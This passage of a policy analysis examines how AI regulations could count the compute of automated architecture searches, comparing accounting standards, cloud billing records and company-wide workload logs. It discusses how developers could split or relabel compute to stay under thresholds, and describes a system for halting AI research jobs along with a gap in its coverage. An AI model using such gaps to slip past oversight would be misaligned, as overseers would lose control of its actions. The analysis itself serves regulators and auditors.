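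Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case rests on how hard it is to say what belongs to a model. In one of their examples, which is close to an automated design campaign, a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a new architecture, then trains a second model on that architecture with less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model is covered because of where its design came from, whether the answer changes if people did much of the work, and what happens when the second model designs a third. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have too many possible answers. States might choose different ones, and companies might arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

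They also argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming, partly because it used more compute on each answer. Training compute will become an even worse guide if automated research finds architectures that need less of it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends model thresholds partly on the grounds that compute correlates strongly with capability "for a given type of AI model". That condition fails when a search changes the type of model, as does the similar condition in Heim and Koessler's defence.

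Some risks don't come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that fails to protect a powerful algorithmic secret, which a foreign government then steals. The winning design of a large search could be such a secret. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but not how they secure architectures. A law aimed at the company could cover both weights and architectures.

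A developer could spread its spending over several legal entities to avoid such a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be conspicuous because so few companies work at the frontier. This seems right for subsidiaries, but may be less so for independent companies that each run part of a search and share the results. To cover them, a law could borrow the RAISE Act's definition of a person, which includes a group of persons "acting in concert".

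They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate on its own, and they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. The problem would arise early with a threshold of $1 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, but MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million in a year, so both would probably have been exempt.

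A dollar threshold could also miss very large searches. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, $1 billion buys about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in the state laws. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same sum will buy almost four times as much compute after five years. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer their figure only as an illustration, and lawmakers could change it or count only spending on compute.

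Accountants would also have to classify each search as general-purpose AI research or other work. A search over small language models usually is general-purpose AI research, while a search for a particle-physics network is not. A search for faster chip kernels could serve both, and the company would have to decide how much of its cost to include. But an error in one project matters less in a company-wide total, especially if the developer spends several times the threshold.

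The proposal's main weakness for covering design campaigns is that its trigger identifies the companies most able to run a large campaign but doesn't reveal the campaign itself. Whether a regulator learns about the search depends on the duties that lawmakers attach to the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave these open, with options ranging from disclosure at regular intervals to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Regular disclosure of major new capabilities would suit a search better than a report at each release, because a search can produce a valuable design long before the company releases a model that uses it.

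### The position in December 2026

No federal law has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the federal government has been trying to weaken state AI rules. In a December 2025 executive order, the president opposed state laws he considered excessive. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Justice Department announced a task force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. Overriding a state statute would take an act of Congress or a court ruling; an executive order can't do it. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

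Congress has considered several drafts of AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that two House members, one from each party, proposed in June 2026 to suspend state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard is possible.

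The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency write a definition based on capabilities, which could cover a model that a design search had made unusually capable for its training compute. States can also revise their own rules. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. SB 53 requires it to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A definition that counted search compute could usually be applied before training, because the search is usually over before the final run begins. But it would be complicated, because the calculation covers thousands of trials, and hard for outsiders to verify, because the main record is often a database that the developer can edit.

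New York may have more freedom to act without new legislation. Its Senate Bill 8828 creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could arguably ask large frontier developers how much compute their design searches used without changing the 10²⁶ threshold.

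## Two rival standards for what to count

EU and US lawmakers have largely left developers to work out whether a design search counts towards a threshold. Two proposals from outside government give opposite answers. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Measuring Training Compute* (May 2024) excludes the search, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count all of it.

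The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in the same month as the brief came out. Its *Publications* page lists no later brief on the subject. Casper and colleagues knew of no other openly available guidelines when they wrote theirs, and they describe the Forum as representing industry interests.

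### What the Forum would count

Three of the Forum's rules affect design searches. The most important is that developers should leave out "discarded versions or branches". In the first section's example, this excludes all 10,000 trials and leaves only the final run, which is a third of the total compute.

Under another rule, several networks count as one model only if they have trained together, at least in part. A chatbot and a separate safety filter are therefore two models, each with its own total. In a search, neither the language model that proposes designs nor a model that predicts candidates' scores trains jointly with the resulting network, so the rule excludes their compute from that network's total.

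The Forum also accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. This allowance is meant for small terms in the formula, such as the arithmetic for normalising values between layers. In the example, the language model's proposals make up about 0.4% of all compute and would fit within this margin. The trials make up two-thirds, so leaving them out would exceed it.

That margin is much tighter than the European Commission's 30%, and it is hard to reconcile with one of the methods the Forum allows. For a first assessment, a developer may multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed. Without a correction for utilisation, the estimate for a run at 30% of peak speed would be more than three times the actual compute.

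### Is a discarded candidate in the final model?

The Forum excludes discarded branches because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". This reasoning is easier to accept for an abandoned experiment than for a design search, because the search's whole output is a choice among candidates, nearly all of which the developer discards.

The reason still holds if taken literally. If the final model trains from scratch, it contains no weights from any of the trials. Picking one of 10,000 ready-made designs conveys at most log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits of information. An evolutionary program makes many such choices, but the result is a description of a network that fits in a short file. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 112 billion bits.

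But a few bits can save a lot of training compute. *Primer* (2021) reports an evolutionary search that used 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP and produced a Transformer variant of the same name. In one comparison, the variant matched the quality of an ordinary Transformer trained with 2.96 × 10²² FLOP while using a third of that compute, a saving of more than nine times the compute of the search. Under the Forum's rule, the new model would be recorded at about 10²² FLOP, the same as ordinary Transformers that it outperforms.

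The Forum's treatment of recomputation supports the opposite conclusion. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The Forum leaves out the extra operations because they don't make the model more capable. By that test, a successful design search should count, because its purpose is to make the model more capable.

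But counting the search doesn't make compute a good measure of capability either. Adding the search compute to the Primer model's total gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, still well below the 2.96 × 10²² FLOP that an ordinary Transformer needs to match Primer. A full count measures how much compute the developer used but doesn't measure the value of the design.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests correcting for the compute saving directly. When a developer trains a model with help from an existing one, for example by distillation, regulators would allow for a saving of up to about tenfold. Architecture search isn't among the four techniques the paper examines, but the same correction would multiply the compute counted for the Primer model's final run by three. It would also apply to a rival that copied the design without searching. However,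 someone would have to measure the saving at a scale close to the final model's, and developers would have an incentive to report a small one.

Consistency with existing estimates is a better argument for the narrow count than the Forum's own. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch's estimates add up pretraining and post-training and exclude ancillary uses such as synthetic data. Much of what analysts know about compute and capability is based on such estimates. A regulator that switched to a full count would have to reset its thresholds, and it could not use a single conversion factor because final training's share of the total varies widely between projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) lists that share for several projects: about two-thirds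 for an early OLMo series, 31% for BLOOM (counting only part of the project), 18% for the latest OLMo models and under 4% for Moshi, a speech model. For these projects, the full count is therefore between 1.5 and more than 25 times the narrow count.

### Seven principles for a full count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer expends on developing a model.
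2. Leave out what others spent on open resources that the developer obtained free of charge.
3. Leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that crossing either one triggers the duties.
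7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

The first principle covers operations that the final model didn't strictly need, such as multiplications by zero, and work less directly tied to its training, such as preparing data or training a teacher model. It also covers discarded attempts. Casper and colleagues mention developers who train several models with different setups and keep the best, much as a design search does. They concede that the rejected models are not "directly upstream" of the final one, but count them as integral to its development.

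A standard that counted only compute "upstream of the final system" would let a developer argue that a rejected candidate lies on a side branch, so its compute should be excluded. Counting all compute used on the project would prevent that argument.

They count this broadly mainly because developers will game a narrow count by moving compute into exempt activities. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, and Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excludes the cost of training R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned. DeepSeek may not have been trying to avoid any rule, but the case shows that a narrow count can understate the resources behind a capable model.

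A search creates the same loophole. Suppose a developer trains ten full-size versions of a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the best. The Forum's rule excludes the other nine as discarded versions, so the total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The first principle counts all ten, which brings the total to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few developers would pay for nine spare runs to stay under a threshold, but many would shift compute from the final run to small trials if the trials also improved the model.

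The second principle also has a gap, because a developer could publish the winning design and then treat it as a public resource whose compute need not be counted. Casper and colleagues foresee this for model components, and suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the new model's development began. A developer could get around this by waiting seven months, but every competitor would have the design in the meantime, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the rule.

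### An itemised entry for the example

A report on the first section's example might contain the entry below. It uses the figures that include idle workers and a price of $1.80 per GPU-hour. For the language model, it assumes 39,000 tokens per proposal, 100 billion active parameters and a price of $10 per million tokens.

| Item | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: 10,000 trials, including failures | 1.2 × 10²² | 14,800 reserved | $26,700 | Trial database; cloud invoice |
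| Language model that proposed designs | 8 × 10¹⁹ | Unknown | $3,900 | Token bill; assumed model size |
| Final training run | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 5,400 | $9,700 | Training log; cloud invoice |
| Public training data | Exempt | | | Second principle |
| **Total** | **1.8 × 10²²** | | **$40,300** | |

The language model accounts for 0.4% of the compute but almost 10% of the cost, the kind of mismatch the sixth principle addresses. A cost threshold can use the token bill even when the FLOP count is a guess. Casper and colleagues also note that machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive but uses none, so a developer facing only one threshold could stay below it by shifting its spending from one kind of data to the other.

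The cost column is uncertain for companies that own their chips. Casper and colleagues exclude labour, operations and hardware purchases from development costs, so such a company has no invoice for the trials. An accounting standard would have to specify what price per GPU-hour it should use.

Whoever counts the compute must also decide where the search began. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes automated searches whose published totals include failed trials but exclude the earlier work of preparing benchmarks, calibrating the starting point and developing the prompts. Under the first principle, the entry should include all of this earlier work, probably as a line for setup and preliminary tests.

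### Burden, secrecy and grey areas

Moshi is an example of how much work a full account takes. Kyutai, the French laboratory that built it, shared logs of 3,534 training runs with López-Rauhut and colleagues, who sorted the compute by purpose. Design and tuning took 71% of the total, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and tests for the paper and the release 11%. The project used about 3 million H100 GPU-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation.

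Outsiders could reconstruct most of a large project because the developer, Kyutai, had kept its logs. But Kyutai supplied only totals for the language-model backbone, and the reconstruction left out extra machines it had rented for three months because too little information about them survived.

Auditors can also concentrate on the largest runs. In the Moshi logs, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, so an auditor could check a few hundred runs and sample the rest. An evolutionary search with 10,000 equal trials has no such large runs, but its trials are so alike that an auditor could calculate the compute of them all with one formula and a database.

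How much burden is acceptable depends on what a high compute total triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds by arguing that a duty such as registering a system with the government has little downside. If a full count puts a harmless model over the threshold, the developer only has to register it. The same mistake would be much more serious under a rule that restricted release.

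Secrecy may be the bigger obstacle for companies. An itemised entry discloses how many designs a developer tried, at what size, and how much it was willing to spend. A competitor could learn a good deal about the developer's plans from this. Published research is often vaguer. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search system at Meta, puts one complete search for a language-model design at "thousands of GPU-hours". A confidential report to a regulator would reduce the problem if the regulator could keep it safe.

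The third principle is also open to dispute. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work, because it is often hard to separate from capabilities work and can make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues see the same difficulty and would require developers to justify each exemption in the report.

They also accept that it will sometimes be unclear what belongs to which model, because no stage of a company's research happens in complete isolation. Basic research, for example, may produce a technique for later models. They rely on the itemised report to show the developer's choices in such cases, and leave open how to handle families of closely related models.

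### One search, five models

Suppose the developer in the example uses its winning design for five models, each with a final run of 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The search and the five final runs together use 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every run were a thousand times larger.

| Treatment of the search | FLOP per model | Sum of the five reports | Above 10²⁵ at 1,000 times the size? |
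|---|---|---|---|
| Charge it in full to each model | 1.8 × 10²² | 8.9 × 10²² | All five models |
| Divide it equally | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10²² | None |
| Charge it once to the company | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²², plus 1.2 × 10²² for the company | No model, but the company's total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

If the whole search is counted toward each of the five models, their reports add up to more than twice the compute the developer used. There is some logic to counting this way, since each model benefits from the whole design and not just a fifth of it. But the overcount could be larger for a real family of models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the final runs of the Olmo 3 series, in two sizes and several variants, at 1.49 million GPU-hours and development at 6.85 million. If all the development were counted toward every variant, even the smallest would appear to have taken almost 7 million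 GPU-hours.

The mismatch is clearest when a method is designed to share compute among models. *Once-for-All* (2019) describes a single large network from which a developer can pick smaller ones for different devices without training them again. The compute used for design stays the same however many devices there are, whereas with conventional methods it grows with each one. Counting the full amount for every small network would make the recorded total grow with the number of networks, even though the compute actually used does not.

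Dividing the search compute among the models keeps the sum correct but makes each model's total depend on later releases. In the enlarged example, if the developer releases one or two models, each is above 10²⁵ FLOP. If it releases a third, each model's share of the search falls to 4 × 10²⁴ and its total to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. A developer could therefore escape its duties by releasing one more model. Dividing the search in proportion to the size of the final runs would prevent it from doing this with a tiny model, but the totals would still change with every release.

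Some campaigns have no natural division. In the system that Peng and colleagues built, five searches run at once and share a ledger. In its work on recommendation software, each search uses a different dataset. When one search finds a promising change, the system tests it on the other four datasets and records the results, including failures, for the language model to read before its next proposals. A trial on one dataset can therefore shape a model for another, so splitting the compute by dataset would be arbitrary.

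Counting the search's compute once, at the company level, avoids both the double counting and the recalculation. It also matches how *Primer* treats its search, as a one-time use of compute that savings in later training runs can offset. However, this count would have no effect under a law that applies only to models, so lawmakers would need to pair it with a company-level threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, preferably one measured in FLOP as well as dollars.

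## Logging every workload: cloud providers and company-wide records

Counting a search's compute toward a company's total only works if somebody records everything the company runs. Chip owners already record much of this to bill customers and find faults. One proposal would have cloud providers use such records to estimate how much compute each large customer uses. Another would have AI companies log every job in a single database and let outside auditors check it.

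### How much compute, and for what

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides the provider's task into compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a customer used, and workload classification, which works out what the customer used them for. It names four classes of AI work: design (experiments with architectures, algorithms and datasets), training, enhancement such as fine-tuning, and deployment. An architecture search counts as design.

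The simplest way to estimate a workload's compute is to take the number of chips and hours from the bill, assume a utilisation, and apply the hardware formula from the first section. More precise estimates use hardware measurements, such as chip counters, memory traffic or power draw. The table lists the data that providers hold, according to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six of them. Its last column applies these data to a design campaign.

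| Data | Do providers collect it? | Use for a design campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number of chips, hours | Yes, for billing; customers can hardly alter it | Gives a ceiling on the campaign's FLOP |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Helps to tell which machines work together |
| Chip activity, memory traffic | Some do | Improves the estimate of utilisation |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Would identify the trials as parts of one search |

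A customer's total is an upper bound on any one of its workloads, for the plain reason that a part can't be larger than the whole:

C(customer) = C(workload 1) + C(workload 2) + … ≥ C(largest workload)

If a customer used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the provider can rule out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on its machines that year without inspecting individual jobs. The same is true of a campaign, which is a set of the customer's jobs. Splitting a search into 1,000 or 10,000 trials doesn't lower the customer's total compute, so counting by customer includes trials that a per-model count leaves out.

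However, the bound doesn't show how customers actually used the hardware. If three customers each rent H100s for 9.3 million GPU-hours, each could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed.

| What the customer did | Ceiling from the bill | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| One training run at 30% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| A search with 1,000 equal trials at 30% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²² |
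| A chatbot service | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | None |

A regulator who saw only the bills would have the same reason to question all three. Most large customers probably run a mixture of services for users, experiments and jobs unrelated to AI.

### Why classification works badly for searches

Classification is supposed to separate these cases, and it probably can for very large training runs. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a steady pace, with regular traffic patterns between machines and little traffic to the outside. But they rate classification as likely feasible only for large-scale pretraining and inference, even though their list of classes includes design. They would also ignore the vast majority of jobs as too small to matter, which could exclude every job in an architecture search.

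Network traffic is an especially poor clue to which machines belong to the same search. Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job, and a provider can use this to group them even when it can't classify the job. But the workers in a search barely communicate, so this method would make one campaign look like hundreds of unrelated small jobs.

Heim and colleagues cite a more promising result, a classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But they point out that researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs. Newer methods also don't identify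 a job's purpose. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks a declared workload against the electric current a chip draws, which can help tell training from inference but doesn't show what the training is for.

The provider could also ask customers what they are running. In the scheme that Heim and colleagues outline, large customers declare this and the provider checks whether its measurements fit. For example, a customer could show that it trained several smaller models rather than one large one, which might put it under different rules. If a threshold counted only single models, a company that truthfully declared an architecture search would therefore show that the threshold did not apply to it. The provider would have good evidence of the campaign's size, but nobody would need it to apply the threshold.

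### What the records of real clusters contain

Operators have published usage records for several clusters, which give some idea of how visible a search would be. For years researchers relied mostly on a record from Philly, a Microsoft cluster. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) calls it the most popular public trace of its time. Later records cover machines that developers used for language models.

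Two of the later records come from such developers. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes Seren and Kalos, two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and compares them with Alibaba's older PAI cluster. *SAKURAONE* (2026) covers a Japanese cluster whose only tenant was developing language models. Two others come from scientific computing. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers the US supercomputer Perlmutter, and *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers a university cluster.

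| Cluster | Small jobs | Where the GPU time went |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 95% of jobs used one GPU | Multi-GPU jobs took more than their share |
| SAKURAONE | 96.7% used 16 machines or fewer | Larger jobs took 73.3% |
| Perlmutter | 85% used one machine with four GPUs | Large jobs took more than their share |
| Kalos | Over 93% used eight GPUs or fewer | Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 96% |
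| PAI | Over 93% used eight GPUs or fewer | Single-GPU jobs took over 68% |

Small jobs make up most of the entries in every log, but at the language-model developers they use little of the GPU time. *SAKURAONE* finds the same pattern in the records of Philly and of Meta's research clusters. An inspector who read only the largest entries in the Kalos log would cover almost all of its compute. A search made of small trials would be in the remaining 4%, along with evaluations, debugging and other small jobs.

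That is reassuring only as long as developers keep working this way. PAI shows that a busy cluster can spend most of its time on single-GPU jobs, and a company that moved its research to automated searches might do the same. Large jobs are also not necessarily final runs. In the logs of the speech model Moshi, large runs dominated even though most of the compute went to design and tuning.

The number of jobs is a poor measure of compute. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that one company's cluster received over 28,000 jobs in a week, which together requested more than 700,000 GPUs, or about 25 per job. (The same GPU counts again each time a new job requests it.) The 10,000-trial search from the first section takes about a week on 64 chips. If each trial were a separate job, the search would have raised the number of jobs on that cluster by more than a third while occupying about as many chips as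 two or three average jobs.

### Low utilisation and broken runs

Usage records also show why assuming 30% utilisation can be wrong for small jobs. On SAKURAONE, large jobs kept their GPUs busy, while small ones spent most of their time with activity below 20%. The pattern was less clear on Perlmutter, where typical activity was 38% for jobs on one to four GPUs, 45% for those on five to eight, and about 20% for the very largest. Perlmutter's operators explain the figure for small jobs by noting that a job gets a whole four-GPU machine even if it needs only one GPU.

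*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), which supplied the data for the 95% classifier, reports median GPU activity of 23% for single-GPU jobs. Half of the two-GPU jobs had activity near zero and the other half mostly ran above 80%, so an average across them would describe neither group.

"Activity" here usually means the share of time in which a GPU is running anything. A GPU can be active all the time and still work at a fraction of its peak speed, so utilisation, as used in the FLOP formula, is lower than activity. The ceiling calculated at peak speed is still valid. It may be the more useful number for a legal threshold, because the customer can use its own records to show that the true figure is lower.

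Hardware failures can distort the records in the other direction, by making one large run look like many smaller ones. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), on a 504-GPU cluster, treats such failures as a normal feature of large training and cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If the scheduling software opens a new entry after each restart, a single run is recorded as more than 400 jobs, none of them very large. The paper recommends tracking a training run as one continuous session. Operators want this because it lets them resume from saved progress, and a regulator would need it to find the largest run.

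Most failed jobs on SAKURAONE stopped early, before using much GPU time. So failures may add less to a campaign's compute there than in the AutoML tests by Kontaxakis and colleagues, where many of the weakest candidates ran for a long time.

The biggest gap in these records is the purpose of each job. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to learn from 500,000 job records how fast language models run on different hardware. The records held each job's utilisation and how it ended, but not which model it ran. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as resembling vLLM, a common program for serving language models. They could have learnt more from the users' job scripts, but did not use them for privacy reasons. On the university cluster, the analysts had to infer even a user's department from account groups. They attributed 61% of the reserved GPU time to chemistry and chemical engineering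 and 5% to computer science, so a large total of GPU time is weak evidence that anyone is developing AI.

### A log of everything a company runs

An AI company doesn't have this problem with its own jobs, because it can read its own code. Larsen and Dean want each company to keep one database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours, with enough information in each entry to work out what the compute was for.

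Every entry records the GPU type and the time window, and the other fields depend on the kind of work. An entry for a research job lists its owner, code and datasets, with pointers to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started. An inference entry gives the model, the number of tokens and the account that sent the request. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has promised not to retain the data. Programs that monitor other jobs have their own entries, with pointers to the jobs they monitor.

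The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and other work, partly by AI and partly by hand. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also serves safety. The core activities are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference to support any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition, but they want to ensure that a company can't do much capabilities research with compute from the other category.

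An architecture search is clearly on the capabilities side of this line. Discarded trials count like any others, so there is no need to settle whether they belong to the final model, or the EU's question of whether a person or an algorithm learnt from them. A search for a better safety classifier is a harder case. It serves safety, but if the winning design would also improve the company's chatbot, the definition seems broad enough to count the search as capabilities work.

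Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with invented shares, first for a company that is not holding back and then for one that has moved compute out of capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Without reallocation | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
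| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under the proposal, a company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, with its method, its chip-conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It would first put this disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reporting. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

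### One campaign in the log

The example from the section on the EU illustrates what this would record. A developer trains 1,000 candidates with 10²² FLOP each and then a final model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each candidate trains on 64 H100s at 30% utilisation, its training takes six days. If 100 candidates train at a time, the search occupies 6,400 chips for 60 days.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Link to the campaign |
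|---|---|---|
| The search program | Close to none | Pointers to the 1,000 trials it started |
| 1,000 trials | 9.3 million | Owner, code and datasets |
| Language model that writes proposals | About 110 | Pointers to the jobs it launched |
| Final training run | 1.9 million | None, if an engineer started it by hand |

The figure for the language model is based on the first section's assumptions about proposal length and model size, with 2% utilisation. If the program mutates designs at random instead, there is no language model entry.

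An auditor who followed the pointers from the search program could add up the compute of the whole campaign. The chip type and hours give an upper limit of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the code and datasets, the auditor could calculate the compute of each trial and reach the true total of 10²⁵ FLOP. Trials that crash are still included because the log records chip use, whereas an ordinary trial database contains only what workers report to it.

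The records are weakest at connecting a search to the model that benefits from it. The pointers record which job started which, so if an engineer copies the winning design into a new file and launches the final run, no pointer connects that run to the search. The auditor has to notice that the same architecture appears in both. This gap would matter for a threshold on models that counted design compute, but not for a threshold on campaigns.

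The developer also has some freedom over where a campaign begins and ends. If the team stops the search halfway, adjusts it and starts a fresh program, the log has two parents with 500 trials each. And if the workers spend a quarter of their reserved time waiting for new candidates, another 3.1 million GPU-hours could count toward either the trials or the idle category. Larsen and Dean count chips as idle when they are not in use, such as spare machines, chips in downtime and newly installed racks. An auditor would need a rule for chips that a search has reserved but isn't using.

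None of this detail would reach the public. The campaign would be counted under capabilities research, adding 6.4 percentage points at a company with 100,000 H100s and 0.64 points at a company with a million. A reader couldn't tell it from a large pretraining run or a month of reinforcement learning. But if a law required such campaigns to be reported, the auditor would only have to group the database entries by the program that started them and report every group above some size.

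### How much an auditor could miss

Larsen and Dean claim that auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. They consider the log, the classification and the published breakdown too weak on their own to verify a slowdown, so the 6% figure assumes further auditing measures. No company has yet put such a system in place, which makes the figure a forecast. They also write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

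Even if the figure is right, 6% of a large company's compute is enough for many searches. If the error is a share of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could have 6,000 of them doing something other than what it reported, slightly fewer than the 6,400 needed for the campaign in the example. A company with a million chips could run nine such campaigns at once within the margin, each using as much compute as the EU's threshold for a model. A two-week breakdown can therefore be accurate enough to show whether a company has shifted its priorities but far too coarse to enforce a limit on one campaign.

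The published disclosure would have one feature that works at a finer scale. The company would describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random with a chance proportional to their compute. This is meant to expose capabilities work under a false label. If a project makes up a share p of the category, the chance that at least one of 30 draws hits it is roughly

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

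At a company with a million chips and 4% of its compute in the category, the mislabelled campaign would make up about 14% of that category, and a single disclosure would have a 99% chance of including it. Splitting the campaign into 1,000 projects wouldn't lower that chance, because each draw would be just as likely to land on one of them. But the description might then cover only one harmless-looking trial, so the auditor would still need the pointers. The much smaller search in the first section, which used 11,100 GPU-hours, would have about a 2% chance of appearing.

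The descriptions cover only the other category, so a correctly labeled search is never in the sample. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the public would learn least about the correctly reported campaigns.

### What companies already track

Parts of such a log exist. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds. It connects every research job that runs inference, including data processing and the sampling that agents do during training and evaluation.

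To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. The system covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. The company's service to customers runs on a separate, more centralised system.

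So OpenAI can give every such job an ID and enforce a rule on all of them at once, which is most of the engineering that a complete log needs. A log for compute accounting would also have to store the GPU-hours used under each ID, but the published description covers only control. The permission check could also miss some design campaigns, because it happens when a job requests output from a model. An agent that proposes architectures makes such requests all the time, but a conventional evolutionary search that trains small networks from scratch may never make one.

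OpenAI can also attribute compute to a purpose when it wants to. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, by the company's estimate, its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute this is, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into an amount.

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) presents a single metric for the productivity of Google's TPUs, with separate parts for scheduling, runtime software and programs. To calculate it, Google has to follow jobs across its whole fleet. That tracking, together with the shares that Anthropic has published voluntarily, makes it hard to argue that a company-wide record is technically infeasible. The remaining work is to agree on categories and allow outside checks.

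### Several providers, each with a part

A cloud provider's total covers only the computing done on its own machines. Ansari rates billing records as ready for use today but notes that they don't combine usage across providers or cover chips that a developer owns.

This is a serious weakness for a search. If the developer in the example rents a quarter of its chips from each of four providers, each provider bills about 2.3 million GPU-hours. Even at peak speed, that is 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each provider could truthfully certify that its customer stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. As with the US cluster rule, splitting the search adds almost no time.

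Heim and colleagues foresee that developers might divide work in this way, and compare it to splitting a bank transfer into small sums to avoid a report. They suggest that providers also report the rate at which a customer uses compute, and watch traffic into and out of the cluster for signs that outside machines are taking part. Both measures suit a single model that moves between providers, but a search spread over four sites uses compute at a modest rate at each one and sends out almost no data. They also propose a standard report that a regulator can add up across providers, which would work if the customer uses the same legal identity everywhere.

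A company knows about all the chips it rents or owns, so its own log can cover every provider, but the log can also leave some chips out. Lifland separates the two things an auditor would have to verify: that the visible compute was used as the company says, and that there is no compute outside the auditor's view. Provider bills are well suited to the second check. If the company's log accounts for 30 million GPU-hours in a fortnight and its providers billed 36 million, the difference needs an explanation. Chips in a company's own buildings have no bill, so an auditor would need purchase records and an inventory for those.

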